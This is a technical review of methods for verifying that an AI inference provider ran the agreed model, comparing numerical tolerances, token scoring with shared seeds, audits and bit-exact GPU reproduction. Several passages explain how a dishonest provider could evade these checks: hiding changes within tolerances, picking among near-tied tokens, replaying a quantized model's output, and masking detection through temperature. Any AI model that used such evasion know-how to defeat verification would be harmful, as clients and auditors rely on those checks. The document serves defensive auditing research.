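Measured thresholds were not always the tightest. On ResNet-152, thresholds set at three times the measured differences left a dishonest provider almost twice as much room as the probabilistic bound did. A verifier can apply both limits and reject any result that exceeds either one.

### Why zero successes may not mean safe text

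The 0% result for Qwen3-8B under measured thresholds is less reassuring than it looks. The model chooses among about 150,000 tokens, so the "nearest" fifth contains about 30,000, and a random token from that group is usually a very unlikely continuation. The table implies that these targets scored around 18 logits below the top token. A plausible alternative is often much closer. If the top token has a probability of 60% and another has 10%, the gap is only $\ln 6 \approx 1.8$ logits.

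The failed attempts moved the gap by 2.1 logits on average, which would be enough to reverse the order of those two tokens. When the thresholds equaled the measured differences, with no safety factor, the average shift was 0.77 logits, which could reverse two tokens if one is at most about twice as likely as the other. Yao and colleagues didn't report tests on the runner-up token, and the shift toward a nearby token might be smaller or larger than toward a distant one. But a provider could probably sometimes choose between plausible words without exceeding the tolerance at any operation.

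A shift of 2 logits is far larger than the typical FP32 differences between honest GPUs, which were between $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-5}$. The limits in these tests therefore seem to have applied to the change made at each operation, not to the accumulated difference. A verifier who reran the whole model would notice the discrepancy, but the dispute could still end at an operation that passes its own check.

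One remedy would be a second rule that applies to the whole run. If no pair of honest FP32 runs differs by more than a small fraction of a logit, a difference of 2 logits should count against the provider even when every operation passes. This would take more computation, because the committee would sometimes have to rerun the whole model instead of a single operation. The rule would also have to rely on measured differences between honest runs.

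### Comparing honest errors with harmful changes

Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, measured both honest errors and harmful changes for the same models. Their system, AFTUNE, lets a client audit a model whose weights are secret. The provider saves hidden states at the boundaries between blocks of consecutive layers and commits to their hashes. The client later selects a block to check. A trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that can prove which program it is running, recomputes the block from its saved input. The block passes if the recomputed output $\hat{y}$ is close enough to the recorded output $y$:

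$$\frac{\lVert \hat{y} - y \rVert_2}{\lVert y \rVert_2} \le \tau$$

The provider uses a GPU and the protected environment runs on a CPU, so their results differ even when the provider is honest. Jin and colleagues measured this difference for Llama-3.1-8B, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and two image models, using blocks of several lengths. The results differed more for longer blocks because rounding errors accumulated over more layers.

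They then searched for the smallest changes that would alter a model's prediction, allowing the provider to interfere at every block boundary at once. In some tests any wrong prediction counted, and in others the model had to make a specified one. The results depended mainly on the number format:

| Format | Honest error | Comparison with the harmful changes |
|---|---|---|
| BF16 | Largest | Overlapping or close in many configurations |
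| FP32 | 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller than in BF16 | Honest error smaller by orders of magnitude in every configuration |
| FP64 | Negligible | Far more separation than necessary |

In BF16, a threshold high enough to accept an honest provider's results often also accepts changes that alter the prediction. Jin and colleagues conclude that this kind of inference verification needs at least FP32.

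Shorter blocks reduce an honest provider's error but don't clearly solve the problem. They also give a dishonest provider more boundaries at which to make changes, so the smallest change at any one boundary shrank too. The changes were largest in early layers and smallest in late ones, where fewer layers remain before the output.

An altered response can still fail in BF16 despite the overlap. A provider who interferes at every boundary needs all the changes to stay within the tolerance, including the large ones in early layers. If only the late changes are small enough, a verifier who checks an early block will catch the provider. This also makes the FP32 comparison conservative, since even the smallest change at any boundary was far above the honest error.

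However, when the search finds a harmful change of a certain size, a smaller one may still exist. A near-tie between two tokens could make the true minimum much smaller. The wide separation in FP32 leaves some room for this, but it doesn't prove that every harmful change exceeds the tolerance.

A tolerance on the length of the whole error vector also lets the provider concentrate all the allowed error in one element. If a hidden state has 4,096 elements of similar size and the tolerance is 1% of the vector's length, the provider can change one element by 64% of its typical size, because the vector is $\sqrt{4096} = 64$ times as long as one element. TAO's percentile thresholds would make such a change stand out.

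Checking more blocks helps only against changes that exceed the tolerance. In one example from Jin and colleagues, a provider corrupts 100 of 1,000 blocks and the client checks 10, so the client has about a 65% chance of finding a corrupted block. If all 100 changes lie within the tolerance, the chance is zero, even if the client checks every block.

AFTUNE also checks fine-tuning, where BF16 was adequate because harmful changes to the weights had to be orders of magnitude larger than the error from honest recomputation. During inference, the weights stay fixed and the verifier can compare their hashes exactly, so a provider can't use the numerical tolerance to alter them.

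Yao and colleagues tested single operations in FP32, while Jin and colleagues found the overlap in BF16 for blocks of whole layers. Neither study tested deliberate changes against operation-level tolerances in BF16. In the TAO tests on Qwen3-8B, the shift in scores grew almost in proportion to the tolerance, so thresholds about 27 times the measured differences might have been enough to reach even the distant targets. Honest errors in AFTUNE were at least 1,000 times larger in BF16 than in FP32. If operation-level tolerances had to grow by anything like that factor, a provider could probably choose almost any token. This is a large extrapolation from two different kinds of check, but it suggests that the 0% result for FP32 is weak evidence about BF16.

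### Time and money as protection

A provider serving requests in real time may have little chance to find such changes, because searching for a change that stays within the tolerance takes much more computation than running the model once.

The time a dishonest provider needs to search for changes within the tolerance gives a chatbot's users some protection, because they would notice a long delay. It helps much less with batch jobs, which may have hours to finish, and with prompts the provider knows in advance. A verifier who relies on this protection should at least require the provider to commit to the intermediate results when it returns the answer, so that it can't spend extra time preparing them. Faster hardware or search methods would also weaken the protection.

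Cost may not stop a provider either. Yao and colleagues argue that finding an effective change costs more than the job pays, but a dishonest provider could gain more than the fee. They mention altered advertising data that sends ads to irrelevant products, and Jin and colleagues mention responses that steer a client's business decisions. One such change could be worth thousands of times the price of a request, in which case a penalty based on the cost of computation would not deter the provider.

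### What it costs to require FP32

Requiring FP32 would make the numerical margin much larger, but few providers would want to serve a large language model that way. When a server generates text for only a few users at once, it spends most of its time reading the weights from memory, so doubling their size could roughly halve the speed. With larger batches, losing the fast 16-bit arithmetic of tensor cores would matter more.

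AFTUNE's reported overhead doesn't seem to include that of switching from BF16 to FP32. Recording and hashing the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B added 14% to inference time with one-layer blocks and 4% with four-layer blocks. The experiments used BF16 unless otherwise stated, so these figures probably apply to that format, which Jin and colleagues consider inadequate for checking inference.

A rule that specifies only "FP32" might not be enough either. PyTorch's documentation recommends TF32 for matrix products in networks that don't need full FP32 precision. TF32 has 10 fraction bits, so the inputs are only eight times as precise as in BF16. A provider could store every tensor in FP32 and still follow this advice, which would remove most of the separation between honest errors and harmful changes. The verifier's rules therefore have to exclude TF32 explicitly.

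## From numerical tolerance to a verdict on generated text

At each step, a language model assigns a logit to every possible next token, and a sampling rule uses the logits to choose one. The client receives the resulting text, not the logits. Small numerical differences usually don't change which token is chosen, but when they do, the rest of the reply can change too.

### When two tokens nearly tie

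Suppose the provider's logits differ from the verifier's by at most $\tau$ for every token. Let $\ell_1$ be the verifier's highest logit and $\ell_2$ the next highest. In the worst case, the provider's logit for the top token is $\tau$ lower and its logit for the runner-up is $\tau$ higher, so the top token's lead on the provider's machine is at least

$$(\ell_1 - \tau) - (\ell_2 + \tau) = (\ell_1 - \ell_2) - 2\tau$$

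If $\tau$ bounds how far the provider's logits can be from the verifier's, the top token can't change when its lead exceeds $2\tau$. For example, suppose the verifier computes 14.30 and 14.22 for the top two tokens, a lead of 0.08. With $\tau = 0.03$, the provider's logits could be as close as 14.27 and 14.25, which keeps the order. With $\tau = 0.05$, they could be 14.25 and 14.27, so an honest provider could return the other token. If $\tau$ instead bounds each side's distance from the exact logits, the two sides can differ by $2\tau$, and the lead must exceed $4\tau$.

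A logit lead of $m$ makes the top token $e^m$ times as likely as the runner-up. With $\tau = 0.05$, the choice is safe only if the top token is at least 10.5% more likely than the runner-up. BF16 numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so two tokens whose probabilities differ by up to 13% can have the same stored logit.

In a test that Karvonen and colleagues cite, Thinking Machines sent one prompt about Richard Feynman to Qwen3-235B 1,000 times, always taking the top token, and got 80 different replies. The replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". After such a split, the two runs have different input text, so their later logits would differ even without rounding error.

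Rounding is more likely to change a long reply than a short one. If it flips one token in 1,000, a 1,000-token reply has a 37% chance of staying the same, and a 10,000-token reply has almost no chance. Yuan and colleagues measured the effect of rounding on a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model running in BF16 without random sampling. Varying the batch size, GPU count and GPU type changed the model's accuracy by up to 9% and its reply length by up to 9,000 tokens.

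### Near-ties between experts

Mixture-of-experts models have the same problem inside the network, where the router sends each token to the few experts with the highest scores. The selection can't change if the lowest-scoring chosen expert leads the highest-scoring rejected one by more than $2\tau$, where $\tau$ now bounds how much any router score can differ between the two computations.

If rounding reverses those two experts, $a$ and $b$, the layer's output changes by about

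$$g\,\bigl(E_a(x) - E_b(x)\bigr)$$

where $E_a(x)$ and $E_b(x)$ are the experts' outputs and $g$ is the weight the router gives them. This change doesn't shrink as the scores get closer. If the router picks eight experts with equal weights, one swap replaces an eighth of the layer's expert output, however small the rounding error that caused it. Later layers inherit the change, and it may alter their routing as well.

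Measurements are consistent with this. Karvonen and colleagues compared the tokens from honest runs with those from a verifier that used the same random numbers for sampling. For two dense 8-billion-parameter models, the tokens matched at about 99% of positions on every GPU set-up. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, the rate fell to 97% when the provider used a single A100 and the verifier an H200. They didn't isolate the effect of routing, so other causes may have contributed.

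Song counted 4,530 tokens for which Qwen3-30B-A3B's router gave exactly the same score to experts on both sides of the cutoff.

### Replaying the provider's tokens

If a verifier generated a fresh reply, it would usually diverge from the provider's reply at some near-tie. If 1% of tokens differ independently, a 500-token reply has less than a 1% chance of matching completely. Verifiers therefore run the prompt and the provider's reply through the model together and check, at each position, which token should follow the provider's preceding text. A near-tie at token 50 then affects only the verdict on token 50, because both sides use the same preceding text at token 51.

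*IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) extends replay to the choice of experts. Its reference run follows the provider's recorded choice of token and experts at every step. The remaining computation has no jumps, so small numerical differences have small effects. The verifier must separately check that the logits and router scores support the recorded choices.

A provider could still write any reply, run the correct model over it, and pass an activation check such as Activation-DiFR, so the verifier also has to check how the tokens were chosen.

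### Scoring tokens with a shared seed

Most services choose tokens at random, in proportion to the model's probabilities. A common method is to add random noise to each logit and take the token with the highest total. If the noise follows the Gumbel distribution, this selects each token with exactly the probability the model assigns to it. The noise comes from a pseudorandom generator, so a verifier with the same seed can reproduce it.

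Token-DiFR, the method of Karvonen and colleagues, uses this to score each token. Let $g_i$ be the noise for token $i$ and $T$ the sampling temperature, which controls how random the choice is. The verifier computes

$$z_i = \ell_i + T g_i, \qquad \text{score} = \max_i z_i - z_{t^*}$$

where $t^*$ is the provider's token. The score is 0 if both sides choose the same token. If the verifier's best total is 14.70 and the provider's token has 14.67, the score is 0.03, which looks like a near-tie. A score of 5 would be hard to explain by rounding of the logits. The method caps very large scores so that a few outliers don't dominate.

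Both sides add the same noise, so the margin condition still applies, and an honest score can't exceed $2\tau$ unless the sampler filters tokens. Karvonen and colleagues used top-p sampling, which keeps only the most likely tokens, up to a total probability of 95%. Rounding can make a token near that cutoff eligible on one side but not the other, and the score can then be large even though the logits barely differ.

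This probably explains some large scores in honest runs. On Llama 3.1 8B, with H200s on both sides, about one honest token in 100,000 scored above 4.3. A limit high enough to accept all of these would also accept nearly every token sampled with the wrong seed, since only 1% of those scored above 5.6. The verifier therefore averages the scores of many tokens.

### How many tokens it takes

Karvonen and colleagues report detection as an AUC, the area under a curve that plots the share of dishonest batches caught against the share of honest ones rejected. The AUC equals the chance that a randomly chosen dishonest batch of tokens scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. With an AUC of 0.999, the honest batch scores higher in one such pair in 1,000. The AUC covers all possible thresholds, including those that reject many honest batches, so the AUC restricted to false-rejection rates of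 at most 1% matters more in practice.

The table shows the ordinary AUC for Qwen3-30B-A3B. The figures in brackets are the average share of dishonest batches caught at those low false-rejection rates, calculated from the restricted AUC assuming its usual scaling.

| Tokens per batch | 4-bit weights | FP8 key-value cache | Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.978 (59%) | 0.832 (8%) | 0.528 (0%) |
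| 300 | 0.999 (95%) | 0.922 (18%) | 0.556 (0%) |
| 1,000 | 1.000 (100%) | 0.979 (44%) | 0.624 (0%) |
| 3,000 | 1.000 (100%) | 0.998 (86%) | 0.702 (0%) |
| 10,000 | 1.000 (100%) | 1.000 (100%) | 0.769 (0%) |

The paper's main result, an AUC above 0.999 for 4-bit weights within 300 tokens, therefore still means that about one dishonest batch in 20 goes undetected at a tolerable false-rejection rate. The batches consist of tokens drawn at random from many replies. Neighbouring tokens in a reply share a topic and style, so 300 tokens from a single reply may be weaker evidence.

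Detection takes many tokens because most tokens are nearly certain, so any similar model would choose them. Even with the wrong seed, 85% of Qwen3-30B-A3B's tokens matched the verifier's. The rate was 93% with 4-bit weights and 96% with the FP8 cache, one percentage point below the rate for honest inference on the A100.

The small temperature change is the hardest case in the table to detect. Sampling at temperature 1.1 makes the noise 10% larger, so the score can't exceed a tenth of the difference in noise between the two competing tokens. Differences between an A100 and an H200 were often larger than that, even when the provider was honest. When the provider and verifier used the same hardware and software, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect the change.

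Cross-entropy, which measures how improbable the provider's tokens are on average, detects the temperature change more easily and needs no seed. But a provider can manipulate it. Karvonen and colleagues lowered the temperature of a model with 4-bit weights until its average cross-entropy matched that of the honest model. Detection by cross-entropy fell to near chance, though Token-DiFR still detected the altered model.

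Averaging can also hide rare faults. In one simulated bug, the sampler chose 1% of tokens at random from the top two candidates, ignoring their logits. The average score missed this on Qwen3-30B-A3B, but a version that counted only the most extreme deviations detected it perfectly with 10,000 tokens. A verifier should probably use several scores and account for the extra false alarms.

### Whether a tie-breaking rule can help

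The two sides could agree in advance that the token with the lower index wins a tie. This settles exact ties when both sides have the same logits, so it would work in the final check of a dispute under TAO, the protocol of Yao and colleagues, because picking the largest of a set of agreed logits involves no rounding. But the provider's logits only had to fall within a tolerance. If one honest GPU computes 14.26 and 14.25 for two tokens and another computes 14.25 and 14.26, there is no tie on either GPU, and they choose different tokens.

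A wider rule might treat all tokens with logits within 0.1 of the top as tied and choose the one with the lowest index. Suppose only tokens A and B are in contention, A has the lower index, and $d$ is A's logit minus B's. Ordinary selection picks A when $d > 0$, while the wider rule picks A when $d \ge -0.1$. This moves the boundary from 0 to −0.1, so two honest GPUs that compute $d$ as −0.0999 and −0.1001 will choose different tokens. There is little reason to expect values of $d$ near −0.1 to be much rarer than values near 0. The rule also selects the less likely token whenever $d$ lies between −0.1 and 0.

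If a rule picks a single token and its choice depends on the logits, the choice must switch from one token to another at some logit values. Near those values, even a tiny rounding error can change the token.

A margin works better in the verifier's check than in the provider's choice of token. The provider picks its top token as usual, and the verifier accepts any token whose total is within $2\tau$ of the verifier's own maximum. This still leaves a boundary between accepted and rejected tokens, but an honest provider can't cross it if $\tau$ is a valid bound. If $\tau$ is a measured threshold instead, an honest provider might occasionally cross it. In either case, a dishonest provider can choose among the accepted tokens.

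### Accepting every token an honest GPU could choose

Song's system, FlashProve-Next, applies this idea to random sampling. For each sampled step, the proof recomputes the logits from the committed final hidden state, and a limit $R$ on the error in each. It then evaluates the sampling rule with the most favourable logit for the provider's token and the least favourable logits for its competitors. Song proved in Lean that this check accepts every token an honest provider could choose, as long as the provider's logits lie within $R$ of the reference.

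Top-p sampling makes this harder, because the errors also make it uncertain which tokens are eligible. Song first considered one pair of cutoffs for the whole vocabulary. With 4,096 tokens and a logit error of 0.1, these admitted 676 tokens per step on average. Testing each token's eligibility separately reduced this to 2.6. For some settings, the simpler method had no valid cutoffs, so an honest provider couldn't have produced a proof.

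The sampling rule divides the vocabulary into groups of 32 tokens, picks a group, and then picks a token within it. If the model gives a token probability $\pi$ and its group probability $\pi_b$, the noise makes the token acceptable with a probability of at most about

$$(1 + 2\delta)\,\pi + \delta\,\pi_b$$

where $\delta$ is roughly $2R/T$. Song estimates $\delta$ at 0.08 to 0.24 for logits computed in BF16 and about 0.0025 in FP32, both at temperature 1. Take a token with a probability of 0.1% in a group with 1%. With $\delta = 0.2$, the check would accept it up to 0.34% of the time, more than three times as often as it should. With FP32 logits, the figure is 0.103%. Song therefore requires FP32 for the logits, even when the rest of the model runs in BF16. Lower temperatures widen the band, to about 0.01 at a temperature of 0.2.

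The provider commits in advance to the secret key it uses to generate the noise, so it can't change the key for a particular request. But each attempt also uses a fresh random number from the provider's server, so the provider could generate several replies and return the one it prefers, with a valid proof. Song leaves this outside the guarantee because it saves the provider no computation.

### Judging a service from many requests

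Guo and colleagues don't decide whether each token was acceptable. Their system measures how far the provider's logits are from a reference and looks for an unusual number of large differences. It works as follows:

1. The provider commits to the model's weights, and during each request it also commits to the logits behind every choice of token or expert.
2. An auditor poses as an ordinary client, receives a reply, and then asks for a proof.
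3. A protected environment on a CPU reruns the request in FP32, following the recorded choices.
4. At each step it converts both sets of logits into probabilities and computes the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between them.
5. The auditor flags the request if the share of steps with a distance above one threshold exceeds a second threshold.

The model's weights stay secret throughout. In tests with honest BF16 runs and FP8 substitutes, the results were:

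| Model | Honest steps with a distance above 0.1 | FP8 steps with a distance above 0.1 | FP8 requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 0.017% | 1.7% | 5.3–9.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.17% | 4.8% | 1.3–3.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.074% | 5.5% | 2.0–5.0% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 0.0066% | 1.6% | 3.0–10.3% |

The ranges cover three sets of questions. Replacing a dense model with a much smaller one was far easier to detect, with 42 to 99% of requests flagged.

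The system flags few FP8 requests because Guo and colleagues set the thresholds to keep false alarms extremely rare. They propose auditing about 3,000 requests a day and rejecting the service if the check flags more than three. Suppose a provider uses FP8 on 10% of requests and the check flags 1% of those. The auditor then expects three flags a day, and the chance of four or more, enough for rejection, is about 35%. The provider's chance of avoiding rejection for 30 days is about two in a million. But if it uses FP8 on only 1% of requests, its chance of being rejected within a month is below 1%.

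The risk to honest providers is less certain. The tests flagged no honest requests, and Guo and colleagues extrapolated from the largest honest deviations to estimate a false-alarm rate below $10^{-5}$ per request. At that rate, an honest service would almost never be rejected. It would be rejected about once in ten years at $10^{-4}$, which might still be acceptable, but on about a third of days at $10^{-3}$. A few thousand requests without a false alarm can't rule out a rate close to $10^{-3}$, so the guarantee depends on the extrapolation.

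An audit also takes 400 to 900 times as long as the original inference. The recording needed for every request reduces throughput by at most 1%.

### What a verdict covers

If a single token's score is above a valid $2\tau$, this proves that the provider departed from the agreed computation or sampling rule. A lower score shows only that an honest provider could have returned the token. In a near-tie, none of these methods can distinguish a token that resulted from rounding from one that the provider chose.

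A single reply may pass verification even if a 4-bit copy of the model generated it. By default, FlashProve-Next guarantees only that fewer than half of the generated tokens break the sampling rule. In tests by Karvonen and colleagues, a 4-bit copy disagreed with the verifier on about 7% of tokens. A provider could generate a reply with such a copy, run the correct model over the finished text, and commit to the second run's results. If the disagreement rate were similar under Song's sampling rule, the reply would probably pass. The provider might save money this way because a single pass over a finished text takes less GPU time than generating it, although Song argues that recomputing the trace saves no computation.

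The statistical methods provide even less evidence about a single reply. If an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that a reply came from an FP8 model, and the check flags 5% of FP8 replies, a pass lowers that chance only to about 49%. If the check allowed mismatches at 1% of steps, a provider could also freely choose five tokens in a 500-token reply, which is enough to reverse a recommendation.

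An auditor can accumulate evidence about a service over many requests, as long as the service can't recognize the audits. Karvonen and colleagues tested five public providers of Llama 3.1 8B at temperature zero, where no seed is needed. Groq scored between their BF16 reference and an FP8 cache, and SiliconFlow scored close to the FP8 model it advertised. The other three scored higher, but two of them used an older chat template, which probably explains much of the difference. A high score therefore shows that a service differs from the reference but doesn't prove that it is cheating. A low score at temperature zero doesn't show that the provider handles other requests honestly, because a dishonest provider could run the full model only at that setting.

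## Reproducing the provider's arithmetic exactly

A verifier who knew exactly which bits an honest provider would return could reject everything else and would need no tolerance. Cankaya argues that this is already possible for inference on NVIDIA GPUs, as long as the software avoids atomic additions. The argument has three premises:

1. The provider's computation is repeatable, so the same set-up always gives the same bits.
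2. The verifier knows the set-up.
3. The verifier can afford to reproduce it.

Some researchers try to meet these conditions by changing the provider's software so that it produces the same bits in many setups, while others imitate the software without changing it.

### A fixed order on every GPU

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud et al., 2025) introduces RepOps, a library of reproducible operators that adds numbers in the same order on every GPU. A matrix multiplication consists of three nested loops. Two run over the rows and columns of the output, and their order can't affect any result, so RepOps runs them in parallel. The third adds up the products for one output element, and RepOps always runs it from first to last. The library also has its own versions of functions such as the exponential. If the hardware follows IEEE 754, the results match bit for bit across GPUs.

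Exact agreement makes disputes simpler than in TAO. The client gives the same job to at least two providers. If their answers differ, each provider sends a hash for every operation, and a referee finds the first operation where the hashes differ. The referee recomputes only that operation, which takes about a hundredth of the computation needed to run the model. The client gets the right answer if at least one provider is honest, but the referee will accept a wrong answer if they all cheat.

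RepOps made inference take 58% longer for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on an A100 and 218% longer on an older T4. For an 8-billion-parameter model on an A100 with more memory, inference took 98% longer. Small matrix products slow down the most because they have too few output elements to use all the cores.

These figures compare RepOps with ordinary FP32 software. RepOps supports only FP32, so a provider that now uses BF16 would also have to give up tensor cores, which Badash and colleagues describe as at least ten times faster than ordinary cores for some calculations. RepOps runs each model on a single GPU, so it cannot run the largest models.

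Arun and colleagues discuss an alternative that Srivastava, Arora and Boneh designed for training. The provider computes in FP64, rounds to FP32, and records which way it rounded when the FP64 value was close to a midpoint between two FP32 values. The verifier follows these records when rounding, so small differences between GPUs disappear. The records took 18 MB per training step for a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The method fails if two FP64 results differ by more than expected, and Arun and colleagues point out that nothing guarantees they won't. For a single operation, the provider could use an error bound to decide which values are close enough to a midpoint to record, although cancellation would make that range wide.

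### Removing the effect of other requests

Most of a provider's setup stays the same for weeks, but the batch size can change at every step. Batch-invariant kernels produce the same output bits for a request whatever else is in the batch.

For matrix products, Thinking Machines compiles one kernel configuration and uses it for every batch size. Attention is harder, because a GPU has to divide a long context among its cores to keep them busy. Standard software sets the number of pieces according to the load, so it might divide 1,000 tokens into four pieces of 250. Thinking Machines fixes the size of the pieces, so 1,000 tokens are always divided into three pieces of 256 and one of 232. With these kernels, all 1,000 runs of the prompt about Richard Feynman produced the same reply, compared with 80 different replies before.

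DeepSeek replaced cuBLAS with its own matrix library for its V4 models and designed two decoding kernels that add numbers in the same order. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes the overall overhead as minimal and the decoding overhead as negligible. Few providers could rewrite their whole software stack.

Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, found that many fast kernels already give each request the same bits in any batch, but the serving software chooses a kernel based on the batch. Detent analyses this selection code to find the smallest set of values it must hold constant. For Llama-3.1-70B there are six, three for attention and three for communication between GPUs. Detent then tunes these constants to the expected traffic.

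*BlockLock* (2026) and *CoRun* (2026) keep the ordinary kernels too, but always give them batches of a fixed shape. The reported costs vary widely:

| Method | Test | Cost compared with ordinary software |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines' kernels | Matrix products | About 20% less throughput |
| The same kernels, tested in *LLM-42* | Matrix products at peak speed | 63% less throughput |
| Thinking Machines' kernels | 1,000 requests to Qwen3-8B | 62% more time |
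| Deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang | Two models on four H100s | 1.67–10.3 times the time per output token |
| Detent | The same two models | 1.04–1.17 times the time per output token |
| BlockLock's fixed batch shape | Two Qwen3 models in batches of four | 5.4–6.9% more time |

The widely quoted 20% slowdown therefore applies only to matrix products, and a whole server slowed much more. The highest ratios for the deterministic modes come from overloaded servers whose queues kept growing. When Xin and colleagues reduced the load in two such cases, those modes still took 2.0 to 2.3 times as long as Detent.

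Batch invariance doesn't make different GPUs produce the same results. Detent's results match only when the GPU type, software version, division of work among GPUs and constants are all the same. With constants tuned for one kind of traffic, computation took up to 4.17 times as long on another, so providers will want to change the constants, and the verifier has to know about each change.

A verifier with the same equipment can check a response by rerunning the request. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a commercial service that fixes its whole hardware and software stack so that anyone can do this in the same environment. The paper reports a negligible loss of performance.

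### Simulating a GPU on a CPU

A verifier without the provider's GPU can simulate it on a CPU, which can reproduce the integer arithmetic inside a tensor core exactly. The main difficulty is finding out what arithmetic the GPU performs.

Badash and colleagues tested the order in which a tensor core adds terms by giving a chosen group large values that cancel and all the other terms tiny values. If the tensor core adds the group first, the large values cancel and the tiny ones remain in the sum. Otherwise, some of the tiny values are lost when they are added to large ones. They used this test to confirm that an A100 adds eight products at a time. Their resulting simulator, Hawkeye, exactly reproduced all 100,000 random products of 16 by 16 matrices. They also report exact matches for 4,096 by 4,096 matrices, but they didn't simulate attention or a whole model.

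Cankaya did both for Qwen3-4B. The emulator has to round intermediate results to BF16 where the GPU does, add the squares in a normalization the way the given version of PyTorch does, and round only once where the compiler merges a multiplication and an addition. Cankaya compared the emulator's output with that of GPUs running CUTLASS, NVIDIA's open-source library of matrix kernels. In the feed-forward half of a layer, every value matched on an A100, L40, L40S and H100. In the attention half, all of the about 71 million values matched in a test on an A100 with 4,000 tokens. The whole 36-layer model also matched on an A100.

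Special functions need their own models. Cankaya recorded the GPU's output for every possible input, which takes a 4 GB table for the exponential alone. Xie and Su replaced such tables with less than 10 KB of coefficients covering eight FP32 functions. Their model, SFU-Sim, matched three GPUs on every input but hasn't been tested on an H100. It also has to simulate the steps the compiler adds. For some exponentials with inputs below −126, for example, these steps halve the input before the exponential is taken and square the result.

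Most providers use cuBLAS, whose code is secret, rather than CUTLASS. When Cankaya assumed CUTLASS's order of addition on an L40, up to 71% of the values in one matrix product differed from cuBLAS's. So he queried cuBLAS for the kernel it would use for each matrix shape, and matched each kernel to one of four patterns of addition. This worked on an A100 and an L40S at every length tested. On an H100 it failed for a 100-token prompt, where 37.9% of the values in one product differed because cuBLAS had used a kernel from a proprietary family called nvjet.

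That gap can probably be closed. Yang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core*, reverse-engineered cuBLAS's order of addition and wrote GPU kernels that follow it. Their kernels matched cuBLAS bit for bit on an H100 and two Blackwell GPUs, except in one case that the researchers attribute to a cuBLAS bug. But someone would have to recheck the reconstruction whenever NVIDIA changes the library.

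### What the provider has to record

Cankaya gives a short list of what the verifier must know, from the GPU model to the batch size. Only the batch size changes often, and recording it takes one number per forward pass. If the server processes prompts and generates text in the same pass, it must also record which requests are at which stage, and their lengths. The provider can publish a hash of one late tensor, such as the last hidden state of a long response, instead of saving every activation. Almost any earlier deviation would change that hash.

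This list covers only rounding, so the verifier also needs the sampling settings and the random seed. Xin and colleagues' tests suggest that the provider should also record how much of a prompt was already in the cache, because this can change the bits in ordinary serving software.

The same effect makes exact checks slower. If a model processes 100 tokens as a prompt and generates 50, it groups the additions in attention differently than if it processes all 150 at once. A verifier who runs a finished reply through the model in a single pass, as the tolerance-based methods do, will usually get bits that differ from an honest provider's, so the verifier has to repeat the generation token by token, with the same batch sizes. Detent avoids this problem. In tests on three models, a single pass over each of 512 sampled replies gave exactly the same token probabilities as the original run.

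### How many responses to check

Suppose a fraction $p$ of the provider's records are false. The chance that $k$ random checks find at least one of them is

$$P = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

With $p = 0.1\%$ and $k = 3{,}200$, this is $1 - 0.999^{3200} \approx 96\%$. The number of checks needed doesn't depend on the size of the service, so a verifier can monitor a very large provider with a modest sample. If the premises hold, an honest record can't fail a check, so one mismatch proves that a record is false.

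The formula assumes that the verifier chooses the 3,200 responses independently, but Cankaya's example uses 50 batches of 64 requests. If the provider falsifies whole batches, the verifier has only 50 independent samples, and the chance of detection falls to about 5%. The verifier could avoid this by choosing one request from each of 3,200 batches. This should take about the same amount of computation, because once the kernels are known, a simulator can calculate one request without the rest of its batch.

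To estimate the cost, Cankaya assumes a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token and requests of 6,000 tokens. Each parameter takes about two operations per token, so the total is

$$2 \times 10^{11} \times 3{,}200 \times 6{,}000 \approx 3.8 \times 10^{18}$$

Spread over a day, this would require about three 192-core server processors running at 60% of peak speed. For 32,000 requests of 100,000 tokens each, the paper's figure of 275 processors seems to assume peak speed; at 60%, it would be about 460. Cankaya expects simulation to require at least ten times as many processors.

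Cankaya's estimate of ten may be far too low. Hawkeye took 41 to 53 seconds to multiply two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices on an Apple M4 Pro, a rate of about 3 billion operations per second. At that speed, a single 6,000-token request would take about five days, and checking 3,200 of them each day would require about 16,000 such chips. Badash and colleagues describe this speed as a baseline they expect to improve, and a server processor has many more cores. Even so, Cankaya's estimate depends on a much faster simulator than Hawkeye.

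Checking on a GPU of the same type takes far less compute, and the GPU doesn't always have to be the same model. In Cankaya's tests, two versions of the H100 and an H200 all gave identical results, so a verifier could use any of them to check the others. An A40 and an A100 gave different results, although both belong to NVIDIA's Ampere generation.

### Where the premises fail

Some widely available software can give different results when the same computation is rerun. *Recency Is the Wrong Axis* (2026), a paper about caching in language models, describes a BF16 computation on NVIDIA's GH200 that matched its own rerun at only 30% of positions. PyTorch's deterministic mode didn't help. The cause was an attention kernel in cuDNN, NVIDIA's library for neural networks, and switching it off made every rerun identical without slowing decoding. The atomic additions that Cankaya found in some kernels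 for integer weights also affected the large model Kimi-K2-Thinking. An exact check would reject honest providers who used any of these kernels, so each set-up needs a repeatability test before anyone relies on an exact check.

A complete record may also have to include other people's requests. Some FP8 systems use one scaling factor for all the activations in a batch, and that factor depends on the largest activation. One client's prompt can then change how the GPU rounds another client's activations. Xin and colleagues say that Detent can't make such a system batch-invariant. The provider would have to record the scaling factor or use a separate one for each token.

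Mixture-of-experts models pose a similar risk. Hugging Face's implementation runs each expert as a separate matrix product, whose size depends on how many of the batch's tokens the router sends to that expert. Other requests in the batch could therefore affect the choice of kernel even if the batch size stayed the same. Cankaya found that repeated runs of three such models gave identical results, but his emulator doesn't cover them. After reading the code for Qwen3's router, he concluded that the router uses only operations the emulator already handles. Exact replay would be especially valuable here because the provider and the verifier would compute identical router scores, so a near-tie couldn't lead them to choose different experts.

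Yang and colleagues point out that a driver update can also change the bits of the result. If a program doesn't include machine code for the GPU it runs on, the driver generates that code when it loads the program, and a new driver may order the additions differently. Cankaya doesn't list the driver separately, so a careful provider should add it to the list.

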